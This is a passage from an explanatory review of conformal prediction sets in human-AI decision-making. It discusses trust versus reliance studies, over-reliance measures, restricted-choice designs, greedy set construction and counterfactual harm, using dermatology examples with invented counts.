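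*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tests whether a system can learn when to show a prediction set and when to withhold it. One of its tests reuses Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's data, in which different people saw sets of 1 to 16 labels for the same photograph. The choice of α determines the size of each photograph's set, and the analysis keeps only the answer of the participant who saw a set of that size. The unaided answers come from another study with the same task, so the results depend on the assumption that the two groups of participants are comparable. Reusing data allows many rules to be tested without new participants, but it can't show how people would react to seeing sets only some of the time.

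Long sets may be useful even when nobody reads them. Cresswell and colleagues propose using them to identify cases that deserve more human attention, since those cases tend to be hard for people as well. They add that coverage may be lower than the target for these cases, so anyone who does choose from a long set should not rely on the stated rate.

The most direct way to shorten sets is to let them omit the correct label more often. For hard unaltered photographs with long sets, coverage was 90% and accuracy 52.8%. If shorter sets reduced coverage to 80%, and people never chose the correct label when the set omitted it, they would need to choose correctly in 66% of the covered cases (0.528/0.8) to match that accuracy. With the long sets, they did so in at most 59% (0.528/0.9). The results for shorter sets make this improvement seem achievable, but nobody has tested it on the same photographs.

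A developer can also limit the size of the sets and let the coverage vary. Hullman and colleagues recommend considering this approach, because people may care more about the size of a set than about its guarantee. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method in which the developer sets a size limit, estimates the resulting coverage, and can relax the limit if the coverage is too low. The guarantee can be somewhat conservative, because it relies on Markov's inequality, a general bound that is often loose. However, a size limit would stop sets from growing on blurred photographs, and that growth kept coverage up in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

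This matters little for the dermatologist with five diagnoses, whose longest possible set is shorter than a top-10 list, but it does matter for tasks such as identifying species or rare diseases. Even for those tasks, Zhang and colleagues doubt that sets are always worthwhile, because the advantages were fairly small and the labelled images used for calibration could instead be used to train a better classifier.

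## Reported trust and actual reliance

In the 2024 image-labelling experiment, people offered to pay about as much for a single label as for a conformal set. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, asked participants directly about trust. Participants reported much more trust in sets, but the study found no difference in accuracy.

### Higher trust with the same accuracy

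Babbar and colleagues recruited 30 members of the public through Prolific and showed them the same 18 photographs from CIFAR-100. Fifteen people saw the model's first choice for each photograph, and the other fifteen saw a RAPS set with α = 0.1. After each photograph, participants rated their confidence in their own answer and the usefulness of the prediction. At the end, they rated their overall trust in the model. All ratings ran from 1 to 10.

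| Measure | One label | RAPS set | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model | 5.87 | 8.00 | < 0.001 |
| Usefulness of predictions | 5.43 | 6.94 | 0.003 |
| Confidence in own answers | 7.21 | 7.88 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% | 0.999 |

Sets also came with higher ratings but little or no gain in accuracy on both the hardest and the easiest photographs. On the third that were hardest for the model, people rated sets much more useful than a single label (7.28 against 5.30), but their accuracy was 66% with sets and 64% with one label. On the easiest third, people with sets were more confident (8.82 against 7.88) but no more accurate.

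The trust result is too large to attribute to chance, even with groups of 15. The accuracy result is less informative because each group's average has a margin of error of about five points, so the data are consistent with a true difference of up to about seven points in either direction. An experiment of this size would probably have missed the 3.7-point advantage of sets over lists that Cresswell and colleagues found on GoEmotions. The experiment also had no unaided group. A separate group of 20 people got 69% right without help, but on different photographs.

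The choice of photographs is a more serious problem. Babbar and colleagues picked six of the 18 from cases in which the model's first choice was wrong but the set contained the true label. The sets for the other 12 also contained it. The group shown single predictions therefore saw a wrong one a third of the time, about the model's usual error rate, while the group shown sets always had the true label among the options. At the stated 90% coverage, about two of the 18 sets should have lacked it. Cresswell and colleagues object that hand-picking cases this way breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

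The sets deserved more trust than the single labels on these photographs, and participants may have noticed. The wording may also have raised trust in the sets. People with sets read that the classifier was "90% sure" that the true label was among those listed, while people with one label read only that it was the top prediction. The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing alternatives from the effects of the sets' perfect record and the 90% figure. It also couldn't detect over-reliance on sets, because every set contained the true label.

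### Measuring reliance on a set

Trust is only one reason why people follow a system, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. They may also want to save time, reduce their workload or avoid risks. Reliance on sets therefore needs its own measures, which come from comparing each choice with the set and the true label:

over-reliance = P(choice inside the set | the set lacks the true label)

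under-reliance = P(choice outside the set | the set contains the true label)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate has its own group of cases as the denominator. The next table gives invented counts for a dermatologist who classifies 100 photographs using prediction sets with 90% coverage.

| | Set contains the true label | Set lacks the true label | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice inside the set | 81 | 9 | 90 |
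| Choice outside the set | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **All cases** | **90** | **10** | **100** |

This dermatologist follows 90% of the sets that contain the true label and 90% of those that lack it, and so can't tell them apart. Over-reliance is 9 in 10, or 90%, and under-reliance is 9 in 90, or 10%. The adoption rate doesn't reveal this problem, because it is 90%, the same as the coverage, and looks like well-judged reliance. A colleague who followed all 90 sets that contain the true label and rejected the 10 that lack it would have the same adoption rate, but could be right in all 100 cases, compared with at most 82 for the first dermatologist.

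In general, with coverage c, over-reliance o and under-reliance u:

adoption rate = c(1 − u) + (1 − c)o

The adoption rate roughly equaled coverage in Cresswell and colleagues' trial. The two rates are equal whenever both kinds of error are equally common, that is, when c·u = (1 − c)·o.

With single labels, too, how often a person follows the AI does not determine joint accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and a person who follows it in two thirds of cases. If the person follows all the right advice and corrects all the wrong advice, joint accuracy is 100%. If the person follows all the wrong advice and only half of the right advice, it is 33%.

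Someone who chooses from a set that contains the true label can still pick the wrong one, an error that can't happen when following a correct single label. Neither rate counts this error, so researchers should separately report how often people are correct when they choose from within a set that contains the true label.

Over-reliance is also hard to estimate because high-coverage sets rarely omit the true label. At 90% coverage, a participant who classifies 18 photographs sees about two sets without it. Researchers could select more such cases, but the stated coverage would then be false for the cases shown. Babbar and colleagues' second experiment included a few such cases, and participants chose a label from the set in 93% of their answers to them.

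Even that figure does not prove that the sets caused the mistakes, since people may already have had the wrong label in mind. A longer set is more likely to contain a wrong label that the person would have chosen anyway. To distinguish these mistakes from ones the set caused, a study needs to record each person's answer before showing them the set.

### Trust in other uncertainty displays

Clinicians have rated and used other displays of uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine physicians reviewed outlines that a model had drawn around infected tissue on MRI scans. To make an uncertainty map, the software ran the model many times with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and coloured the areas where the model was uncertain. Each physician reviewed 30 cases, half of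 them with the map.

With the maps, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds, and ratings of the outlines' quality rose from 3.4 to 3.7. The higher quality ratings are odd, because a map doesn't alter the outline, and Duan and colleagues had balanced the two halves for the size and position of the lesions. The maps may have helped physicians see that an outline was sound, or they may just have made the model look more competent.

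Duan and colleagues report trust only as an average over good and bad outlines, so it is unclear whether the maps raised trust in good outlines and lowered it in bad ones, as they ideally would. The map marked the faulty area in four of five cases where the model had clearly failed, but the study did not measure whether the physicians then corrected the outline. The shorter review time is a benefit if the maps led physicians straight to the doubtful areas, but not if physicians stopped looking elsewhere. About one in ten outlines with uncertainty below the study's chosen cut-off was still unreliable.

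Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did record decisions. They found that accuracy rose while trust fell, nearly the opposite of Babbar and colleagues' result. In 2021, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. Each received three of 21 examinations. They judged the images first without help, then with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

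The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Participants' accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6% on the examinations the AI got right and fell from 62.3% to 57.5% on those it got wrong. The gain was statistically significant, but Rainey and colleagues do not report that the loss was. A high confidence percentage did not guarantee a correct diagnosis, since the AI gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence. No group saw the AI's diagnosis without a confidence percentage, so it is unclear how much the percentage mattered.

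Students' trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 during the session, and qualified radiographers' trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2. Only 78 of the 94 participants gave a final rating, so part of the change could reflect which participants gave one. Some loss of trust was reasonable, since the AI was right in 57% of cases. But participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so they probably lost trust because the AI disagreed with them or its heat maps looked implausible. Disagreements in which the AI was right could have lowered their trust just as easily.

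Neither study tested conformal sets or had participants choose from a list of labels, so the results can't be applied directly to conformal sets. They do give reason to doubt that a rise in clinicians' trust is evidence of better decisions, or that a fall is evidence of worse ones.

Interviews help to explain why reported trust can differ from actual reliance. For *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists who had used AI in their work or research. Seventeen said accuracy and reliability were important to their trust, and all 18 named the time the system takes or saves. Sixteen named the reputation of the institution behind the system, and ten named their colleagues' opinions. These are sensible reasons to adopt a system, but an institution's reputation doesn't help a radiologist spot a wrong label on a particular scan. Seven of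 the radiologists worried that they or others would come to depend too much on AI, mostly in the future. One expected to become more alert in order to catch the system's mistakes.

### Outcomes to report in a trust study

Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust and confidence ratings don't reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. They are nearly as critical of some behavioural measures. Of the 22 studies in their review, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, eight report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often they switched their answer. None of these measures shows whether people followed the AI in the right cases. Thirteen studies report over-reliance, but only eight report under-reliance.

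Ten of the studies use a finer measure, relative AI reliance, which measures how often people switch to the right answer when their first decision was wrong and the AI was right. Nine use its counterpart, relative self-reliance, which measures how often people keep their first decision when it was right and the AI was wrong.

Both can be adapted to sets. In an earlier example, a dermatologist's first opinion fell outside the set in 16 of 100 cases. The set contained the true label in nine of these, the opinion was right in five, and both were wrong in two. Suppose a clinic now replaces its display with one that the dermatologist trusts more:

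| Final decision when the first opinion was outside the set | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the true label (of 9 cases) | 6 | 8 |
| Kept a correct opinion (of 5 cases) | 3 | 1 |
| Right in total (of 16 cases) | 9 | 9 |

Relative AI reliance rises from 67% to 89%, relative self-reliance falls from 60% to 20%, and accuracy stays the same. Something like this could have happened in Rainey and colleagues' study if the AI had been right less often, so that the losses equaled the gains. The dermatologist now gives up four of five correct opinions when the set omits the right diagnosis, which would lower accuracy if coverage fell. If the clinic looked only at trust and accuracy, it would miss this and conclude that the new display was more popular and harmless.

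A dermatologist's first opinion can also be wrong but still be in the set. The set then neither confirms nor contradicts it, and the dermatologist has to compare it with the other labels. These cases should be counted separately.

A trust study of conformal sets should report over-reliance and under-reliance, with the number of cases behind each, and how often people pick the true label when the set contains it. It should record people's first decisions so that others can compute the two relative measures. It should also report the accuracy of the person alone, the model alone and the two together. It can include trust ratings alongside these results, preferably split by whether the set contained the true label. Raees and Papangelis add that few studies follow reliance over time, and that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, often on tasks outside their expertise.

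Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, come closer to this standard, though with single predictions instead of sets. In one experiment, 100 participants solved visual puzzles, 80 of them with predictions from an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Cohen and colleagues reported separately how often people agreed with right predictions and how often they replaced wrong ones with the correct answer:

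| Information shown with the prediction | Trust (1–5) | Agreed when AI was right | Corrected AI when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation by a language model | 3.95 | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Probability of each answer | 4.54 | 75.8% | 37.5% |

People gave the probabilities the highest average trust rating, but with only 20 people per group, the differences in trust and in both kinds of reliance could be due to chance. Accuracy was 60.5% with probabilities, not significantly better than with the prediction alone. In a second experiment, which used logic questions from a law-school admission test, the language model's explanations had both the highest trust rating and by far the highest accuracy, at 72.5%. Higher trust did not always come with higher accuracy, though, so researchers have to measure both. In the same experiment, people rated probabilities slightly above experts' explanations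 for trust (4.00 against 3.80), but were right less often with probabilities (47.0% against 55.5%).

### How people may misread coverage

A coverage rate of 90% applies to many cases taken together, but users can easily mistake it for the probability that the set on the screen contains the correct label. The displays in the experiments by Babbar and colleagues and by Cresswell and colleagues encouraged this mistake by presenting the rate as the probability for each set.

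In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), Jessica Hullman collected misreadings of conformal prediction from papers about its medical uses. The main one is the belief that it provides individualized uncertainty. She cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that describes it as producing "personalized measures of uncertainty".

A conformal score does not reliably detect distribution shift, because a model can be confident about a very strange image, yet some papers describe the score as a measure of how strange a new case is. Developers using newer methods still have to specify which kinds of shift to protect against, though some papers suggest that these methods keep their coverage under any shift. Hullman also criticises sceptics for dismissing all conformal methods because of the limits of the simplest one.

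Researchers have made these mistakes in print, so busy clinicians probably make them too. But no published experiment seems to have asked users what they think a stated coverage rate means. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* does not settle whether people misunderstand coverage as they often misunderstand confidence intervals. In *conformal prediction and people*, Hullman writes that the experiment would ideally have included sets whose stated coverage was false. That would have required a lot of hand-picking, because coverage stayed fairly high on most of the altered images.

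Some participants in the same experiment may also have misread the sets in another way. Of the 26 people who said they trusted the predictions in their sets, half concentrated on the labels at the top. This is a reasonable way to use a sorted list, but the coverage rate applies to the whole set, so the first label can be wrong far more than 10% of the time.

Misreading the coverage rate could cause either kind of error. A dermatologist might give up a correct opinion because it is outside the set, as in the earlier example. The same dermatologist, shown a single label for a very clear photograph, might take 90% to mean a one-in-ten chance of error and order a needless biopsy. Researchers could test for this misreading by showing people sets of one, two and five labels, all with a stated coverage of 90%, and asking how many of the next 100 sets of each size will contain the true label. People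 who answer 90 for every size are applying the overall rate to each size, although the actual rates may differ.

### When higher trust is a benefit or a hazard

More trust improves decisions only if it leads people to follow sets when that is better than relying on their own judgement. In the 16 cases where the dermatologist's first opinion was outside the set, keeping every opinion would give five right answers. Always switching to a label in the set would give up to nine, depending on how well the dermatologist chose. If every set had two labels and the dermatologist chose at random, the expected number would be 4.5, slightly worse than ignoring the sets. If the dermatologist picked the true label 80% of the time when it was in the set, the expected number would be about seven. More trust is therefore most useful to people who tend to reject good sets but can choose well within them.

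Switching to a label in the set can lower accuracy if the sets get worse and trust stays the same. Suppose the clinic buys a new camera, and in 16 such cases the set contains the true label in only four while the dermatologist's opinion is right in nine. Switching every time would mean a net loss of at least five correct diagnoses. A dermatologist who had learned to trust the sets with the old camera would have no warning unless the clinic kept checking coverage against biopsy results.

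Inexperienced users may be most at risk, because uncertainty displays may raise their trust the most and they may be the least able to catch the AI's mistakes. In Duan and colleagues' study, uncertainty maps raised trust by 0.9 points among residents and 0.4 among the most senior physicians. In Rainey and colleagues' study, wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3, while correct feedback helped both groups about equally. The evidence is thin, since the first study had three physicians at each level and the second had fewer than 100 final decisions on wrong AI diagnoses.

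Trust that varies from case to case is more valuable than high average trust. After their experiment, Cohen and colleagues calculated how participants would have done if a simple rule had accepted the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the person's own answer. Accuracy on the visual puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but nobody has yet used the rule in practice. With conformal sets, the equivalent would be to accept most singletons and treat a long set as a reason to check. An expert could benefit from this without trusting the model more overall, as long as the clinic has confirmed on its own cases that the singletons are usually right.

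## Requiring the expert to choose from the set

In a free-choice system, the expert has to judge when to follow the set, and nothing ensures that people judge this well. A restricted system removes this judgement by accepting only labels from the set. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues proposed this design in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022). A dermatologist shown the set "mole, melanoma" would have to enter one of the two, even if the spot might be something else.

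They reason that the designer can then control how often the system misleads the expert and how hard the remaining choice is. Smaller sets make the choice easier but omit the true label more often, and then the expert is certain to be wrong. If experts could also answer from outside the set, the result would depend on how well they had learned when to do so. Hullman and colleagues describe dropping every label outside the set as one of several strategies, and the restriction makes it compulsory. In the earlier formula for joint accuracy, b becomes 0, so J = c·a and joint accuracy cannot exceed coverage.

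The same system can be set to show the expert every label, which leaves the expert working alone, or only the model's first choice, which leaves the decision to the model. This holds as long as every set includes at least the first choice. Later versions add this rule because the simple score can produce empty sets, which would leave the expert nothing to choose. Because both settings are available, the best setting is at least as accurate on average as either the expert or the model alone, but finding it is difficult.

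### A model of the expert's choices

Before anyone has used the system, the designer has to estimate how accurate an expert would be with sets that the expert has never seen. Straitouri and colleagues use the multinomial logit model, a standard model of how people choose among alternatives. It starts from the expert's confusion matrix, a table of how often the expert, working alone, gives each answer for each true label. If the set contains the true label y, then

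probability of a correct choice = C(y, y) / (sum of C(y, y′) over all labels y′ in the set)

Here C(y, y′) is how often the expert alone answers y′ when the true label is y. Suppose that when A is true, an expert answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15:

| Set | Calculation | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60/1.00 | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.60/0.85 | 0.71 |
| A, C | 0.60/0.75 | 0.80 |
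| A | 0.60/0.60 | 1.00 |
| B, C | A is missing | 0 |

Removing B helps more than removing C because the expert more often mistakes B for A. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* describes an "expert verifier", who never confuses labels, and a "random guesser", who confuses all of them equally. Both are special cases of the formula.

The formula assumes that the odds between two labels stay the same whichever other labels are in the set, so this expert would favor A over B by 0.60 to 0.25 with or without C. This assumption is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and many experiments suggest that people violate it. If B and C look alike, an expert who would have answered C will probably switch to B when C is removed. In the worst case, B gains all of C's 0.15, and the set "A, B" gives a success rate of 0.60, no better than working alone. Straitouri and colleagues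 simulated experts who behaved as in this worst case. The system still helped them classify ordinary photographs, because many sets contained only the true label.

Another simplification is probably more serious. In the basic formula, the expert's accuracy depends on the true label but not on the photograph, so an expert who recognises 60% of melanomas has the same 60% chance on a sharp image as on a blurred one. Real experts tend to fail on images where the model is also uncertain and the sets are long and help least, so the formula probably overstates the benefit. Straitouri and colleagues also tried a version that separates cases by difficulty, which should reduce this problem.

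### Finding the best error rate

The search for the best α is short because there are few values to try. The threshold is always one of the calibration scores, so m calibration cases allow only m different thresholds. The clinic with 19 photographs would have 19 candidates, from α = 0.05 to α = 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The method then works as follows:

1. For each candidate α, compute the threshold from the calibration sample.
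2. Build the sets for a second sample of labelled cases, the estimation sample.
3. Use the logit formula to estimate the expert's chance of success on each of these cases, counting 0 if the set lacks the true label, and take the average.
4. Subtract a margin of error from each average, which gives a lower confidence bound, and choose the α with the highest bound.

If both samples have m cases, the margin is √(ln(m/δ)/(2m)), where δ is the accepted risk that any of the m estimates is off by more than the margin. With 1,200 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 6.5 percentage points, and the method guarantees an accuracy within 13 points of the best possible. With the clinic's 19 photographs, the margin would be about 40 points, too large for a useful guarantee.

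The method does much better in practice than this guarantee suggests. The margin is the same for every α, so the α with the highest estimate also has the highest lower bound. In simulations with ten labels, the average relative gain over the expert alone was 47.6% with 160 cases in each sample and 48.7% with 1,200. The margin accounts only for the sampling of cases, not for errors in the logit model or the confusion matrix.

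The marginal coverage theorem of conformal prediction requires the developer to fix α without looking at the calibration scores, but this search uses those scores to choose α. For their coverage guarantee, Straitouri and colleagues therefore rely on a related result about coverage given a particular calibration set, which requires a larger sample. The search itself uses neither guarantee and would work with any family of sets controlled by a single parameter.

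The best α also depends on the expert. In the simulations, more accurate experts got a smaller α and longer sets, which makes sense because they need the model less and lose more when the set omits the correct label. A clinic that set one α for all its dermatologists would probably give the most accurate ones sets that are too short.

### Simulated gains

All the results that Straitouri and colleagues report come from simulations. Some used artificial tasks and artificial experts. The table gives the accuracy of these experts when they had to choose from sets, in tasks with ten labels:

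| Expert alone | Model alone 30% | Model alone 50% | Model alone 70% | Model alone 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 58% | 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| 70% | 72% | 79% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

An expert and a model that are each right half the time reach 68% accuracy together. A poor model does no harm, because the search then selects larger prediction sets.

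Other simulations used real answers, though from people who had not seen sets. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, with about 50 human answers for each photograph. People were right in 94.7% of cases. Straitouri and colleagues computed a confusion matrix from these answers and used the logit model to predict what the same people would have chosen from sets. For three classifiers with accuracies of 92.8% to 96.4%, people's predicted accuracy with sets was 98.7% to 99.0%. With the best top-k lists, under the same restriction, it was 96.7% to 98.0%.

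These figures would mean that people made about 80% fewer mistakes, which seems too optimistic. People and classifiers are both more likely to misclassify a photograph of a cat that could be a dog, but the simulated expert is no more likely to get it wrong than any other photograph of a cat. The results are good evidence that the method is worth testing, but they only weakly indicate how large the benefit would be.

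### Restricted and free choice with real participants

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this requirement in an experiment with 2,751 lay participants, who classified noisy photographs into 16 categories. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* reports that people working alone were right on about 77% of these photographs and the classifier on about 85%. Participants who had to choose from the prediction set were more accurate than those who saw a set but could give any of the 16 answers.

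In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, Giovanni De Toni and colleagues explain the result by comparing two counts from the free-choice version. Participants chose the true label when the set lacked it less often than they chose a wrong label when the set contained the true one. This comparison is not quite the relevant one, because many of the wrong answers may have been labels inside the set, which a restriction would still have allowed. The restriction helps only people who would otherwise choose a label outside a set that contains the true one, and who would choose correctly within the set.

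In the earlier table of 100 photographs, the dermatologist chose outside the set in nine cases where it contained the true label and in one where it did not. If restricting the choice to the set led to the right diagnosis in six of those nine cases, the dermatologist would gain six correct diagnoses and lose at most one. The colleague who followed all 90 good sets and rejected all 10 bad ones would gain nothing from the restriction and could lose ten correct diagnoses. The restriction therefore suits people who can't tell good sets from bad. Lay participants looking at noisy photographs had little information beyond the image that the classifier also saw. A physician who has examined the patient may be better at spotting a bad set, so the result may not apply to physicians.

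Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also found a way to choose α from people's actual answers, without the logit model. They assume counterfactual monotonicity, which means that someone who picks the true label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. This assumption lets them learn more from each answer than they would by trying every α on many people and comparing the averages. That simpler method would also lead to many wrong answers while poor values of α were being tested.

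Suppose a participant sees five labels for a photograph of a bear and correctly chooses "bear". The method counts this as a success for every smaller set that contains "bear". If the participant chooses wrongly, it counts as a failure for every larger set. Sets without "bear" count as failures whatever the participant chooses. A single answer therefore provides results for many values of α. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez report an exponential improvement in regret, the accuracy lost during the search, over standard methods that use each answer to evaluate only the α just tried.

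*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) later extended the restriction from labels to actions. In its experiment, 1,600 participants from Prolific played a game in which they fought a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles, putting out one burning tile at each step. An AI agent rated the burning tiles, and the system let players choose only among those with ratings close to the best. At the best setting, players with this help lost about 30% fewer tiles than players without it, and they performed 2.3% better than the AI agent alone.

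The advantage over the AI agent was statistically significant but small. The best setting was strict, allowing only tiles within about a tenth of the full rating scale from the top. People could thus improve on a much stronger agent when the system blocked most of their mistakes. No group saw the same suggestions and was free to ignore them, so the experiment doesn't show that the restriction was necessary. The team acknowledges that one toy game may not represent real decisions. For classification, *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the restriction to several experts who each choose from the set.

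### Sets built around one expert's mistakes

In the logit example, "A, C" was a better set than "A, B" for that expert. A conformal method can't produce "A, C" if the model ranks B above C, because a label enters only after every label with a higher probability. De Toni and colleagues use an example with three labels to show how much this restriction can lower accuracy. Here the labels are three diagnoses.

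The model gives a spot a 0.40 probability of being a mole, 0.35 of being melanoma and 0.25 of being basal cell carcinoma, and these probabilities are exactly right. When the spot is a mole, the dermatologist guesses at random. When it is a cancer, the dermatologist names the right one 60% of the time and otherwise says "mole".

| Set | Can a conformal method produce it? | Dermatologist's accuracy |
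|---|---|---|
| mole | yes | 0.40 |
| mole, melanoma | yes | 0.41 |
| mole, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma | yes | 0.49 |
| melanoma, basal cell carcinoma | no | 0.60 |

The most accurate set leaves out the most probable diagnosis. Without "mole" as an option, the dermatologist always identifies the right cancer when there is one, so accuracy is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. But the 40% of such patients who have a harmless mole would all get a cancer diagnosis. Few clinics would want that set, and the example shows a problem with maximising average accuracy as much as a problem with conformal prediction.

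De Toni and colleagues also prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time as the number of labels grows. With 16 labels, a computer can check all 65,535 possible sets, but with 100 labels there are too many to check. Showing only the model's first choice always achieves at least 1/L of the best possible accuracy, where L is the number of labels. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee much more, unless P = NP.

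Their practical alternative is a greedy algorithm that runs in rounds. In round k, it considers only the model's k highest-ranked labels. It starts from an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever remaining label gives the highest expert accuracy under the logit model, until it has added all k. After the last round, it returns the set with the highest estimated accuracy from any round. Every non-empty conformal set consists of the model's top k labels for some k, and the algorithm evaluates that set at the end of round k, so the greedy set never has a lower estimated accuracy than a conformal set.

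The greedy algorithm can still miss the best set, as it does in the example above. The estimated accuracy of a single label is its probability, so the algorithm always starts with the label the model rates most likely. In the example, it would start with "mole" and end up with all three diagnoses, at an estimated accuracy of 0.49. Such failures must have been rare in De Toni and colleagues' simulations, because the greedy sets did as well there as those found by exhaustive search. A clinic might even welcome this limitation, because the set always includes the diagnosis the model rates most likely.

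De Toni and colleagues simulated experts on the same collection of photographs, at four levels of noise:

| Noise | Expert alone | Model alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Second | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Third | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Highest | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Greedy sets added at most 1.4 points to the gains from conformal sets. They helped more in artificial tasks with weak experts. One simulated expert was right 30.3% of the time without a set, 52.5% with the best conformal sets and 56.7% with greedy ones. In one such task, the greedy sets were larger overall but two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the label the expert most often mistook for it.

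The comparison favoured the greedy method because the simulated experts followed exactly the logit model it used to build the sets, which real people would not do. Greedy sets also lack the conformal coverage guarantee. Giving up that guarantee for a gain of about one point on photographs seems unwise, although it could be worthwhile for an expert who often confuses particular labels.

### Correct answers that the set rules out

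The main objection to a restricted system is that the expert can't correct a set that lacks the true label. An increase in average accuracy can hide these cases. Suppose a dermatologist is right in 70 of 100 cases alone and in 78 with a restricted system, but 4 of the original 70 are now wrong:

| | Right with the system | Wrong with the system | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 66 | 4 | 70 |
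| Wrong alone | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| **All cases** | **78** | **22** | **100** |

The system corrects 12 diagnoses and makes 4 wrong, for a net gain of 8. Those four patients would have been diagnosed correctly without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez call this counterfactual harm, and here it occurs in 4% of cases. They acknowledge that restricted systems cause this harm and propose that designers limit how often it happens.

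A clinic can't normally fill in such a table, because the same dermatologist can't diagnose a photograph for the first time both with and without the system. But under the assumption of counterfactual monotonicity, someone who finds the true label among all the options would also find it in any shorter set that contains it, so harm can occur only when the set omits the true label. The clinic can then collect unaided diagnoses, build the sets afterwards and count the cases where the diagnosis was right but the set omits it. Nobody has to use the system, so the measurement puts no patient at risk.

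No experiment can verify the assumption, because it concerns what the same person would have done in a situation that never occurred. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution about relying on it when the stakes are high. They also use a weaker assumption that experiments can check: on average, people do at least as well with a smaller set that contains the true label. The weaker assumption gives only a range for the harm.

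Suppose the sets omit the true label in 4 of the 70 cases that the dermatologist gets right alone, and contain it in 20 of the other 30. The dermatologist alone therefore makes 20 errors in the cases where the set contains the true label. Under the weaker assumption, the sets can't increase that total, but the errors could fall on different cases, and in the worst case all 20 would be cases that the dermatologist had got right alone. Harm is then between 4% and 24%, which is too wide a range to support many conclusions.

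To keep harm below a limit, the designer starts with short sets and lengthens them until

(number of correct unaided answers that the sets omit + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ harm limit

where n is the number of cases with unaided answers. With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, the sets may omit at most four correct answers. With a limit of 1% they may omit none. The method is a form of conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from missing labels to other kinds of error. Its guarantee is again an average, and it depends on counterfactual monotonicity and on new cases resembling the old ones.

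Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez tested the method on the noisy photographs with five classifiers. Every setting that removed labels caused some harm. The most accurate settings exceeded a harm limit of 1%, so a clinic with that limit would have to accept lower accuracy to protect more of the answers its physicians already get right. Real participants' choices showed the same trade-off as the logit model, although the model's accuracy estimates differed from the real ones.

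This answers part of the objection. The clinic can choose how often the system will block a correct diagnosis, but in those cases a dermatologist who is sure of a melanoma still can't enter that diagnosis. Free choice doesn't eliminate harm either. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study were free to disagree with the AI, yet they did worse with its help on the examinations it got wrong. A fair comparison would measure harm in both kinds of system.

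### The weight of each harm

The 4% figure does not distinguish between types of error. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) divides such a table further by whether the patient has the disease, which separates cancers that the clinician would have found alone but misses with the AI from false alarms that the AI causes.

Weighting errors by harm can reverse the conclusion. The earlier values were 20 units of harm for a missed melanoma and 1 for an unnecessary biopsy. If the four spoiled diagnoses are missed melanomas and the twelve corrected ones are avoided biopsies, the system causes 80 units of harm and prevents 12, even though accuracy rises by eight points. If the four are unnecessary biopsies and the twelve are melanomas that would have been missed, it causes 4 units of harm and prevents 240.

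Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to minimising this kind of harm at all. They give a hypothetical example with three options for latent tuberculosis. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who kept switching to the less harmful option would end up with a more harmful option than the first. The comparisons form a circle because they count how many patients do better or worse, but not by how much. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare treatments by their average utility, which can't produce a circle.

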